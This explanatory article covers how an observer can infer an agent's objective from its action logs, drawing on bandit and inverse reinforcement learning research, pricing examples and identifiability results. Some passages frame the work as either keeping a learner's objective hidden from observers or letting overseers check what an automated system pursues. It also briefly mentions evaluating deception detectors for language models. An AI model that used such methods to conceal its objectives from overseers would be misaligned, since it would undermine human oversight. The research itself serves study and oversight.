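# What an adaptive agent's action logs reveal about its objective

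## What can a log of actions tell an outside observer?

Inferring an agent's objective from its actions means using a record of what it did to work out what it wants and how much it values each of its options. The observer does not see what the agent got in return. Pricing is the usual example. *Private Sequential Learning* (Tsitsiklis, Xu and Xu, 2018) describes a firm that wants to know, before it launches a product, which price will bring in the most revenue. The firm surveys customers about one test price, learns whether revenue would rise or fall if it charged slightly more, and chooses its next test price accordingly. A competitor joins the surveys, or interviews people who took part, and records each price, but never learns how the customers as a whole responded.

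Suppose the prices in the competitor's notebook run $40, $20, $30, $25, $27.50. The drop from $40 to $20 suggests that the firm found $40 too high, and the move back up to $30 suggests that it found $20 too low. By the fifth entry, the competitor can use research the firm paid for to expect a launch price between $25 and $30.

The European Union's *Implications of E-commerce for Competition Policy* (2018) reports that a majority of the retailers consulted in a 2015–2017 inquiry tracked competitors' prices online. Presumably most of them wanted ordinary shop prices, but price tests that firms run publicly end up in the same data.

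The firm in this story is the *agent*, or *learner*, a system that repeatedly chooses actions and changes its choices based on the results. An agent can be a company, a person or software. Its *objective* is what it tries to maximise or achieve, which here is revenue. The *action log* lists the agent's actions in time order, without their results. The *observer* is any outsider who has the log, such as a competitor, an auditor or a regulator. Many agents act for someone else, a *principal*, as a pricing program acts for the shop that runs it.

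### Arms, gaps and regret

The simplest mathematical model of such an agent is the multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, once called one-armed bandits, that look alike but pay out differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, in which an algorithm has a fixed set of options, called *arms*, and a fixed number of rounds. In each round it picks one arm and collects a random reward whose distribution depends only on that arm. It sees this reward but not the rewards the other arms would have given. If a shop is setting prices, each arm is a price, and the reward is that price if the customer buys and zero otherwise.

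The algorithm gets reward data only for the arm it picks, so it sometimes has to pick an arm that does not look best to find out more about it. This is *exploration*. For example, a shop that always charges $6 will never find out whether $4 would have done better. Picking the arm that looks best on present information is *exploitation*.

Suppose a shop offers an app to 10,000 customers, one after another, at one of three prices. The shop does not know in advance how many people will buy at each price.

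| Price | Customers who would buy | Average revenue per customer | Gap | Customers offered this price | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 50% | $2.00 | $0.40 | 1,600 | $640 |
| $6 | 40% | $2.40 | none | 8,000 | none |
| $8 | 20% | $1.60 | $0.80 | 400 | $320 |

An arm's *gap* is how far its average reward falls below the best arm's. The shop starts by offering the three prices in turn. After 1,200 customers, the results for $8 look bad enough that the shop drops that price. It then alternates between $4 and $6 until customer 3,600, when it drops $4 as well and offers $6 to the remaining 6,400.

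*Regret* is the total reward the shop lost by not charging the best price from the start. It equals each arm's gap multiplied by the number of times the shop used that arm, summed over all the arms. Here the regret is $960, out of the $24,000 the shop could have expected from charging $6 throughout. A shop that kept rotating the three prices to the end would have lost about $4,000. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, write the same sum as Σ Δᵢ E[nᵢ], where Δᵢ is the gap of arm i and E[nᵢ] is the expected number of times the learner picks it. They call a learner *low-regret* if this total grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The rotating shop is not low-regret, because its losses grow in proportion to its number of customers.

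The observer sees only the "customers offered this price" column and the order in which the prices were offered. That is enough to rank the three prices, because a learner of this kind uses better arms more often. Guo and colleagues treat ranking as easier than what they call the *inverse bandit* problem, which is to estimate from the actions alone how far each arm falls short of the best one. The observer can't recover each arm's absolute value, because adding a dollar to every reward wouldn't change the learner's behaviour.

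### Actions that respond to results

All of this depends on the shop changing its prices because of what it saw. Guo and colleagues give a counterexample called explore-then-commit, in which the learner picks arms at random for a fixed period, then always picks the one with the best average from that period. This method has low regret, but an observer can see only which arm won and not by how much, because the earlier choices were random.

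A real price log shows how hard it can be to tell which kind of learner is at work. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025) describes tests in which 437 volunteers added the same groceries from the same store to their baskets at the same time on the delivery platform Instacart, then took screenshots of the prices without buying. The researchers could use 193 of the submissions. About 74% of the items appeared at more than one price. At one Safeway store in Seattle, a box of Wheat Thins crackers cost $3.99 for 8% of shoppers, $4.31 for another 8%, $4.69 for 22% and $4.89 for 62%.

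The $4.89 price may have been winning, but a random split with the same fixed shares would have produced the same screenshots. Instacart maintained that customers saw the different prices at random, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). To tell these explanations apart, the volunteers would have had to check some weeks later whether the shares had changed.

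### States, policies and Russell's question

In most tasks, unlike in a bandit problem, an agent's choice changes its later options. For example, a robot that turns left is then in a different place. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formulates this sequential case as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another after a given action, and a *reward function* that gives the agent a number for each such move. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means changing the policy to collect more reward over time. In this case, the observer's log usually contains the states as well as the actions. Estimating the reward function from such a log is called *inverse reinforcement learning*.

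In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), the computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced this problem to AI researchers. He asked whether an observer could determine the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning" (quoted by Guo and colleagues). Much of the later work instead assumed an agent that had already learned to behave optimally. Someone who observed the shop only after it had learned would see the last 6,400 entries of its log, all of them $6. They would know that $6 had beaten the other prices, but not which price came second or how close it came. Any information the log holds about $4 and $8 is in the first 3,600 entries, above all at the points where the shop gave up on each.

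### Three secrets

People who worry about what a log reveals often have different concerns, and a measure that addresses one may not address another.

One thing a log can reveal is a single person's data, such as whether a particular customer would pay $8 for an app. Xu, Xu and Yang (2020), in *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping*, note that the price each participant would pay varies from person to person and can be far from the price the firm is looking for. A shop could therefore hide every individual purchase and still reveal that it was homing in on $6. Most research on private learning, including the work on differential privacy (a guarantee that one person's data can change an output only slightly), protects individuals' data.

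The $6 is the answer the learner is searching for, and keeping it from others is *learner privacy*. Tsitsiklis and colleagues focus on the fact that the learner doesn't know the answer at the start either, so it has to find the answer while preventing others from inferring it from the same actions. Xu (2019) points out in *Query Complexity of Bayesian Private Learning* that someone releasing a data set can add noise to the entries first, but a learner can only change which actions it takes, because the observer sees them as they are. If a shop offers a customer $6, for example, its rival also sees $6.

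A log may also reveal the purpose that the agent or its principal pursues, which the agent typically has from the outset. Tsitsiklis and colleagues contrast their learner with an agent that travels through a network towards a destination it already knows, taking detours so that nobody can guess where it is going. They also describe a learner who queries a database about several quantities and privately decides how much weight to give each one. The database holds all the quantities but not the weights, so its owner might try to infer the weights from the pattern of questions.

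An observer can easily confuse the purpose with the answer, because inferring one usually requires assuming the other. If the shop in the table wants as many users as possible and does not care about revenue for now, it will settle on $4, where half the customers buy. A rival who assumes the shop is maximising revenue will wrongly conclude that $4 brings in the most money, when another price would bring in 40 cents more per customer.

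### What the observer has to work with

The rival with a notebook has the actions and nothing else. Most of the theory gives the observer more than that.

Researchers often also assume that the observer knows the agent's learning algorithm. Guo and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that experimenters often run well-known, off-the-shelf methods. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) shows how much this knowledge can help. In one example, a person plays slot machines that pay either one or zero and follows the rule "win-stay, lose-shift", which means repeating the last machine after a one and switching after a zero. An observer who knows the rule can infer every reward from the next choice, whereas the person just seems restless to an observer who doesn't know it. Tsitsiklis and colleagues also let their adversary know the learner's strategy,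 because they want secrecy guarantees that hold in the worst case and therefore also against an adversary who knows less.

In the sequential case, the observer may need further details. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the observer sees every state and action and knows the agent's learning rate, the size of the step by which it adjusts its policy after new results. The observer does not see the policy or the rewards.

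An observer may instead have the probability of each action. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, imagine watching a friend at a casino who follows a sensible randomised strategy that you do not know. They assume that you can estimate how likely your friend was to choose each machine in each round. They call this "grey-box" access, whereas an observer with "white-box" access knows the algorithm exactly. A probability is more informative than a single action because it shows how close the decision was. It is also harder to obtain, since an agent that acts once per round shows only one draw. One way round this is for many people to query the same system at the same moment, as the Instacart volunteers did, so that they see many draws at once. The crackers' 62% is an estimate of this kind.

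Petriconi and colleagues also change the observer's target to what the learner *believes* about the arms, which may differ from the arms' actual rewards. If a run of unlucky customers had led the shop to drop $6 early on, the rival would have inferred the wrong price from the log too.

Some observers get the policy itself. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer receives the learner's policy parameters after each update, together with samples of its behaviour. Xu and colleagues point to a common situation that gives an observer nearly this much access. In federated learning, a central server trains a model by repeatedly sending the current version to many users' devices and collecting their corrections, so anyone who joins as a user receives each version.

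Finally, an observer may be able to probe the agent. Chan and colleagues put a robot between a person and the slot machines. The person names a machine, the robot plays that one or a different one, and the person sees the reward and names the next. The robot never sees the rewards, but it can play machines the person would have ignored and watch whether the person later asks for them. Similarly, a competitor can probe a pricing program by placing orders and watching how the price moves.

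### Leak or oversight

Tsitsiklis, Xu and their co-authors treat this kind of inference as a leak, because the observer benefits from the learner's research without doing its own, or uses the result against the learner. Chan and colleagues treat it as a way to help the learner. In their example, a robot tidies a desk for someone who is still finding out how they like it arranged. If the robot assumes that its owner already knows, it will mistake each experiment for a preference, so it has to model the owner as a learner. An overseer who wants to check what an automated system is pursuing faces the same inference problem.

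The Instacart screenshots fit both readings. Groundwork Collaborative and its partners published them on behalf of shoppers on December 9, 2025, and on December 22 Instacart announced it was ending the price tests. A rival delivery service could have collected the same screenshots to learn which prices Instacart's retailers thought worth testing.

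## Why does an agent's final behaviour leave its objective uncertain?

Suppose Ruth and Ben each play a row of three slot machines that pay either a dollar or nothing. Ruth's machines pay $0.90, $0.50 and $0.40 per play on average, and Ben's pay $0.90, $0.89 and $0.10. After enough plays, both have learned which machine is best, and from then on both logs show only plays of machine 1.

An observer who arrives at that point can't tell Ruth from Ben. Yet giving up machine 1 would cost Ruth 40 cents a play and Ben only one cent, so a casino could get Ben to switch for two cents a play but would have to pay Ruth more than 40. As with the shop's long run of $6 offers, the log entries that could distinguish them came earlier, during exploration, and many observers see only the finished policy.

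### Rewards that fit any behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed an agent that already behaves optimally in a sequential problem and described all the reward functions under which its policy would be optimal. When rewards depend only on the state, a reward function belongs to this set exactly when, in every state, the agent's action leads to a future worth at least as much, on average, as the future any other action leads to. In the course slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives this condition from the definition of an optimal policy.

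A reward of zero everywhere fits any action log, because every future is then worth zero and every action is optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that any constant reward has this effect. They add that an observer can also fit the log by assigning a positive reward to whatever the agent did in each state and zero to everything else, though this only restates the agent's actions.

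According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell chose the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, but it only breaks ties and adds no evidence. Ruth and Ben have identical logs but different objectives, so any tie-breaking rule gives the same answer for both and is wrong about at least one.

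### Potential shaping

Sensible-looking rewards are no easier to tell apart than the zero reward and similar rewards.

Suppose a delivery robot starts at a depot and can reach its customer over a bridge or through a tunnel. A delivery over the bridge earns 10, and one through the tunnel earns 8 because the tunnel is damp. The robot's *discount factor*, γ, is 0.9, which means it counts a reward that comes one step later at 90% of its value. From the depot, the bridge is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the tunnel 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the robot always takes the bridge.

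Now give every state an arbitrary number Φ, its *potential*, with zero for the state where the trip ends. To the reward for each move, add

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this addition, called *potential shaping*, never changes which policy is optimal. The table shows two applications to the robot. The "tunnel lover" has a potential of 20 in the tunnel and zero elsewhere. The "tunnel avoider" has potentials of 9 at the depot, 10 on the bridge and 8 in the tunnel.

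| Move | Original reward | Tunnel lover | Tunnel avoider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to bridge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge to customer | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Depot to tunnel | 0 | 18 | −1.8 |
| Tunnel to customer | 8 | −12 | 0 |
| **Value of the bridge route** | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| **Value of the tunnel route** | 7.2 | 7.2 | −1.8 |

The bridge beats the tunnel by 1.8 in all three columns, so the robot's log is the same in each. Its objective may reward delivering parcels. It may instead reward entering a tunnel above all else, but penalise coming out at the far end enough to keep the robot out. Or it may ignore parcels and slightly penalise tunnels.

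The trick works because the robot gains a state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure. The two amounts are equal when discounted back to the depot, so along any route everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which is the same for all routes. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, can lead to a suboptimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

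Even a full record of the robot's training may not establish what its objective is. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but has the shaping potentials added to its initial estimates of each action's value. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and under a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. The robot's apparent preference for tunnels could therefore come from high initial estimates of their value.

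Bandits escape most of this. They have only one state, so shaping adds the same constant to every arm and leaves the gaps alone.

### What more evidence buys

An agent's mistakes give information about its objective. Suppose Ruth and Ben never settle on one machine, but pick each with a probability proportional to exp(average payout / λ), where λ sets how random their choices are. With λ at 10 cents, Ruth plays her machines about 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7% of the time, while Ben plays his 52.5%, 47.5% and 0.02% of the time. An observer who knows λ can recover the difference in average payout between two machines by multiplying λ by the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. For Ruth's first two machines, that gives 10 × ln(97.6/1.8), or about 40 cents.

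Cao and colleagues worked out what the same assumption yields in sequential problems. Their agent maximises its reward plus a bonus, weighted by λ, for keeping its choices random, and the observer knows λ, the discount factor and the *dynamics*, meaning the probabilities of moving between states. The rewards that fit a policy π are then exactly those of the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next state),

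where v can be any function of the state. In other words, the policy fixes the reward up to shaping and no further. A count of unknowns shows why. With 100 states and 4 actions there are 400 rewards to find. The four probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, and one unknown per state is left over.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that a better algorithm cannot recover the missing numbers, because the limitation is in the model rather than in any particular estimator: two such rewards produce data with identical distributions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem from finite sets of states and actions to far more general sets, including continuous ones. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies agents that respond to one another, and finds that an observer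 who sees one fixed pair of policies may be unable to recover even a reward that preserves the other player's best responses.

A change of circumstances can help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a second robot has the same rewards as the first but is more impatient, so a reward one step later counts only half as much. If the robots' objective is to deliver parcels, the impatient one values the bridge at 5 and the tunnel at 4, so it takes the bridge. If their objective is to use the tunnel, it values the tunnel at 18 − 0.5 × 12 = 12 and takes the tunnel. A single trip by the impatient robot therefore rules out one of the two explanations.

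Cao and colleagues proved more generally that the policies of two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or dynamics determine that reward up to a constant, provided the two problems differ enough in how actions affect what comes next. If the problems barely differ, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of environment matters with two small grid maps that have the same reward features but different layouts. A reward learned on one map works on both, but a reward learned on the other can fail on the first.

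*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure for choosing environments. It is meant for settings such as a robotics lab that can easily change an object's friction or weight but has to pay a skilled operator for each demonstration. The method first cycles through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly chooses the environment where a demonstration would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. After n rounds, the worst-case loss from using the inferred reward in any of these environments shrinks roughly as 1/n, however many environments there are. In the paper's experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. In an environment outside the set, some error can remain no matter how much more data is collected.

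Assumptions about the reward can also substitute for data. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for rewards with a simple structure, such as being zero almost everywhere. This helps if the true reward has that structure. For the delivery robot, the assumption would be misleading, because the sparsest column in the table is the tunnel avoider's, with only one nonzero entry.

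### Goals and ways of planning

So far, the observer has known how the agent turns its goals into actions, whether the agent does so perfectly or with a known amount of noise. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It considers an AI system that watches people to learn what they want. Because people make systematic mistakes, the system has to infer both a reward function and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward function into a policy. The system observes only the policy.

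Any reward function then fits any policy, given the right planner. For the robot on the bridge, the candidates include these:

| What the robot wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To deliver parcels | Well |
| Nothing | It follows its fixed route whatever it wants |
| To do exactly what it does | It takes the best-looking next step |
| Not to do what it does | It takes the worst-looking next step |
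| To avoid delivering parcels | It gets everything exactly backwards |

Watching the robot in more environments doesn't rule out any of these rows, because each can be extended to cover whatever the robot does there. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider this problem worse than ambiguity that a second environment can resolve.

Armstrong and Mindermann mainly argue that the usual scientific preference for the simplest explanation does not identify the agent's goal. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every goal-and-planner pair yields the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three middle rows of the table come close to that minimum, since each consists of the policy plus a line or two of code. The last row is about as simple as the first because it only adds two minus signs.

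The sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is probably longer than any of the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how biased the person is and in which situations. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate description of a person's planner has to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann support the claim that the sensible explanation is longer with examples, but it remains a conjecture, while their claims about the degenerate explanations are theorems. The theorems also depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is short. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations like reversing a sign take little code.

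### How much rationality an observer has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour. People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann end their paper with the hope that, given a few minimal assumptions of this kind, data would be enough to identify the objective.

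Modest assumptions about how an agent chooses its actions can rule out some explanations of its behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an observer who wrongly assumes that the agent fits the standard noisy model, in which errors become rarer the more reward they lose. The inferred reward still has the right optimal policies as long as the real agent tries every action sometimes and its best actions most often. This condition doesn't restrict how often the agent errs or which errors it prefers, yet it rules out the robot with no preferences, which would have no reason to favour the bridge, and the robot that does the opposite of what its objective requires. It doesn't rule out the robot whose objective is to do exactly what it does.

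I would not stretch this result far, though, since the guarantee covers only the optimal policies.

An observer who also wants to rank the remaining policies can be wrong only about λ, which just rescales the rewards. A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics can make even the inferred optimal policies wrong, and an observer who assumes a perfectly optimal agent cannot tolerate any error. Villin and colleagues report a milder effect when the observer knows the dynamics and which features the reward depends on. An imperfect demonstrator then adds an error proportional to how far it falls short of optimal.

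The AI researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans give examples of how a wrong model of an agent can lead an observer to infer the wrong objective. In one, someone who wants coffee walks to a café, not knowing that it has already closed. An observer who assumes that people know everything relevant will conclude that this person wanted a walk rather than coffee.

In one simulation, programs inferred how much a character called Alice cared about finishing a tedious task. She had nine days and did it on the last one. After six days, a program that assumed rational choice plus random noise was very confident that she didn't care about the task. A second program allowed for the possibility that Alice had one well-known bias, giving too much weight to the present. This was enough to prevent the mistake, and the program never became confident that she didn't care.

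Checking a model's predictions won't necessarily expose such errors. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly, and a model with the right goal but a slightly wrong account of how the work leads to it might do worse. Researchers could try to learn the agent's biases from data as well, but Skalse and Abate note that a 2019 attempt by Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties.

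### When the ambiguity matters

This uncertainty often doesn't matter. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares the ambiguity a data source leaves with the ambiguity a given use can tolerate. If someone wants a second robot to make the same deliveries on the same roads, any of the three columns in the shaping table will work, because each leads the robot over the bridge.

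Now suppose the bridge closes, and a robot that turns towards it ends up back at the depot. A robot whose objective is to deliver parcels switches to the tunnel, which is still worth 7.2. An observer who had attributed the tunnel avoider's rewards to it would expect it to keep turning towards the closed bridge, with a penalty of zero, and never deliver anything. The correct shaping term for a failed attempt, 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9, would make the prediction correct. But nobody had seen the robot turn towards the bridge and stay at the depot, so the log can't determine this number.

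Skalse and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. Wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, some reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can take any values at all. Skalse and Abate then showed that if the dynamics differ in even one state, two rewards that fit the same behaviour can be as far apart as their measure allows, and that a small change in the discount factor can have the same effect. These are worst cases, and they don't imply that a typical guess will be so far off. The result on dynamics also assumes that rewards can depend on the next state. However, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments can guarantee transfer even when the reward remains partly unknown.

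Knowing an agent's objective may not be enough to predict its behaviour, because the agent also acts on its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. The observer knows which outcome the system maximises and sees the results of both treatments, and the system's beliefs about those results are correct. In the data, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure reading. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone that reading.

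Two models of how the body works fit the data equally well. Under one, treatment 1 now succeeds in 80% of patients and treatment 0 in 20%. Under the other, treatment 1 succeeds in 40% and treatment 0 in 80%. The observer can't tell which model the system has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

Observers may lack both pieces when the agent is a language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with animals, whose basic drives people can usually guess. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent is optimal, generalises perfectly and acts in environments the observer designs, but says these conditions are unlikely to hold for language models.

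Bellot and colleagues also show that an observer can still rule out some choices. If a choice is provably worse than an alternative under every model that fits the data, a competent agent will avoid it in the new setting too. Such guarantees are easier to get when the new conditions were already common in the old data. In the medical example they weren't common enough, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

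## How does exploration reveal the value an agent puts on each option?

An observer can learn much more about how Ruth and Ben value each machine by watching from their first play, and knowing the rule each uses to give up on a machine, than by seeing only where they end up. A player needs just a few plays to see that a machine is far worse than the best one, but a great many if it is slightly worse. The observer can therefore estimate how bad a machine looked to a player from when the player gave up on it.

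Guo and colleagues worked this out for two standard learning algorithms. In their version of the inverse bandit problem, every reward lies between 0 and 1, and one arm is best. The observer has a single log of T rounds and knows the algorithm and its settings.

### Successive elimination

A learner that uses *successive elimination* follows these steps:

1. Play every remaining arm once.
2. Work out each arm's average reward so far and its *confidence width*, a margin of error that shrinks as the number of plays, n, grows. A standard choice is √(2 ln T / n).
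3. Drop every arm whose average is at least two widths below the highest average.
4. Repeat until one arm remains, then play that arm to the end.

The learner waits for a difference of two widths because either average could be off by one.

Suppose T is 10,000 and the learner drops an arm after 200 plays. The width is then √(18.42/200), or about 0.3035, so the arm's average was at least twice that, 0.607, below the highest. The learner kept the arm after 199 plays, so the difference was then less than 0.609. One more reward from each arm can change the difference by at most 0.01. Without seeing any rewards, the observer can tell that the learner measured a difference between 0.607 and 0.619, and estimates the gap at about 0.61.

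The true gap may be somewhat different, because luck still affects the average payouts after 200 plays. If the two machines pay a dollar 80% and 20% of the time, luck typically shifts the measured gap by about 4 cents. The learner's estimate includes this error, so the observer's estimate does too.

If luck evens out, a learner drops an arm after about 8 ln T / gap² plays. In 10,000 rounds, Ruth would drop her third machine after about 295 plays of it and her second after about 460. Ben would drop his third machine after about 115 plays, but his second pays a cent less than his first, so he would need about 737,000 plays of it before dropping it. At the end of the log he is still alternating between the two, with about 4,940 plays of each, and the observer can conclude only that their payouts are within about 12 cents of each other.

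### Upper confidence bounds

Other learners never drop an arm for good. One that uses *upper confidence bounds* scores each arm by its average reward plus its confidence width, and always plays the arm with the highest score. An arm can score high because its average reward is high or because the learner has rarely tried it. The learner plays bad arms less and less often.

To estimate an arm's gap, the observer looks for the last time the learner tried that arm and later went back to the best one. (The observer takes the most-played arm to be the best.) When the learner tried the arm, its score was at least as high as the best arm's. When the learner went back, the best arm's score was at least as high as the other's. Between those two moments the learner had played the worse arm just once and the best arm not at all, so the scores had hardly changed and must have been almost equal. Setting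 them equal gives

best arm's average − other arm's average ≈ other arm's width − best arm's width.

Suppose that in a log of 10,000 rounds, the learner played one arm for the 60th and last time when it had played the best arm 5,000 times. The widths were √(18.42/60), or 0.554, for that arm and √(18.42/5,000), or 0.061, for the best arm. The gap between the arms is therefore about 0.554 − 0.061, or 0.49.

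The observer would learn more about Ben under this rule. Ben would play his first machine about 5,800 times and his second about 4,200 times, and the widths for those counts differ by one cent. But luck would typically shift the result by more than half a cent, so the observer still couldn't be sure which machine was better.

### Why the observer has to know the rule

Both calculations depend on the number of plays, n, so one might try to estimate the gap without knowing the agent's algorithm. A good learner plays a bad arm roughly ln T / gap² times, up to a constant, which suggests estimating the gap as c × √(ln T / n) for some fixed c.

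The right c depends on the algorithm. 200 plays imply a gap of 0.61 if the learner uses successive elimination, but 0.26 if it uses upper confidence bounds and has played the best arm 9,800 times. An observer who picks the wrong c misestimates the gap by the same proportion however long the log gets. Guo and colleagues show that the error of such an estimator does not shrink as T grows.

An observer who knows the type of algorithm but not the constant in its confidence widths can still recover the ratios between the gaps. The shop in the first section stopped offering its $8 price after 400 customers had seen it, and its $4 price after 1,600 had. Under successive elimination the gap is proportional to 1/√n, so the gap for $8 must be √(1,600/400) = 2 times the gap for $4. This matches the true gaps, which were 80 and 40 cents.

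Explore-then-commit removes even this because its early plays are random. If the random period's length is proportional to T^(2/3), say 460 rounds out of 10,000, Ruth's log would consist of 460 random plays followed by machine 1, and so would Ben's if he picked the right machine. With only about 150 plays of each machine, he would pick his second machine roughly two times in five. Someone who watched Ben start over many times could use that frequency to learn how close his machines are, but a single log isn't enough.

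### Less regret leaves less to read

How accurate can an observer be? Guo and colleagues proved a lower bound that holds for every learning algorithm and every method of inference. If the learner is expected to play a suboptimal arm n times, the observer's expected error about that arm is at least

(1/16) × the smaller of 1 and 1/√n

in at least one of two nearly identical bandits. (The proof assumes that each arm pays either 0 or 1, with a probability between ¼ and ¾.)

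The two bandits differ only in the average reward of that one arm, by about 0.3/√n. With 200 plays, the difference is about 2 cents on a one-dollar machine. Someone who saw all 200 rewards could not reliably tell which of the two machines produced them. The observer can't do better, because they see only the actions that the learner based on those rewards.

For 200 plays the bound is 0.0044, far below the 4 cents of error that chance typically causes. The bound is useful mainly for showing how the minimum error scales, which doubles when an arm has a quarter as many plays. The errors of the two estimators above scale the same way, apart from a logarithmic factor. The error from averaging the observed rewards does too, so an observer who knows the algorithm loses little accuracy by not seeing the rewards.

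A learner that plays bad arms less often has lower regret but tells the observer less about those arms. For standard algorithms, the number of such plays grows only with the logarithm of T, so, as Petriconi and colleagues point out, the lower bound on the observer's error shrinks only as 1/√(log T). Halving the bound from its value at 10,000 rounds requires ln T to quadruple, which takes 10,000⁴ rounds, or ten quadrillion.

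The value a learner puts on each option is easier to infer when the learner explores more. Guo and colleagues also study algorithms with wider confidence widths, in which (T^α − 1)/α replaces ln T. With T at 10,000 and α at 0.25, this term is 36, compared with 9.2 for ln T. The learner then plays bad arms about four times as often, and the observer's error roughly halves.

Their simulations support this. They ran an upper-confidence learner 100 times on two arms with average rewards of 1 and 0.5 and considerable noise, in logs of 500 to 5,000 rounds. Raising α from 0.15 to 0.25 increased regret and reduced the observer's error. When they plotted squared error against regret, the results for both settings fell on the same line, with squared error halving each time regret doubled. In a version with four arms, the observer's error was largest for the worst arm, because the learner stopped choosing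 it soonest. In theory, though, the error relative to the size of the gap should be about the same for every arm, since both the gap and the sampling error are proportional to 1/√n.

A more practical experiment concerned battery charging, where a laboratory may try one protocol after another and run more tests on those that seem to make batteries last longer. Guo and colleagues took 20 protocols from a published set of 224 and modelled battery lifetimes using a mix of laboratory data and physical simulations. At high temperature, average lifetimes in the data ranged from 573 to 1,208 cycles. They ran an upper-confidence learner 250 times to search for the best protocol and estimated lifetimes from its choices. The estimates improved as the logs grew. An outsider with such a laboratory's test schedule could therefore estimate how long batteries last under the protocols it rejected, without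 testing any batteries.

In a smaller comparison of four protocols, the observer estimated one protocol's lifetime more accurately at low temperature. All four had similar lifetimes there, between 901 and 962 cycles, so the learner needed more tests to rule that one out. In an experiment with data on genes that affect influenza replication, the error barely depended on whether the learner had 100, 200 or 400 options.

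In all these experiments, the learner was a program that followed exactly the rule the observer assumed, so the results provide little evidence about a laboratory whose staff sometimes overrule the algorithm.

### Options that share features

So far, playing one arm has told the learner nothing about the others, but a film service that learns a customer likes one slow French drama also learns something about whether they will like another. In a *linear bandit*, each option is described by a list of d numbers, such as a film's scores on d features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, with the same weights for every option. An observer who recovers the weights can estimate the value of every option, including those the learner never tried.

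*One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for a learner that uses *phased elimination*. In each phase, the learner plays a planned selection of the remaining options, estimates the weights from that phase's rewards and drops every option whose estimated reward is below the best by more than a set tolerance. The tolerance halves each phase. If an option survives a tolerance of 0.5 but not one of 0.25, its expected reward is roughly 0.25 to 0.5 below the best.

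The observer starts with the options that the learner dropped in the last phase, because the tolerance was smallest then. The observer gives all of these the same estimated reward, a little below the best option's reward, which the observer is assumed to know. The observer then picks d of them that lie in very different directions and solves d equations for the d weights. If the options were nearly alike, their equations would be nearly the same, and a small error in the estimated rewards would cause a large error in the weights.

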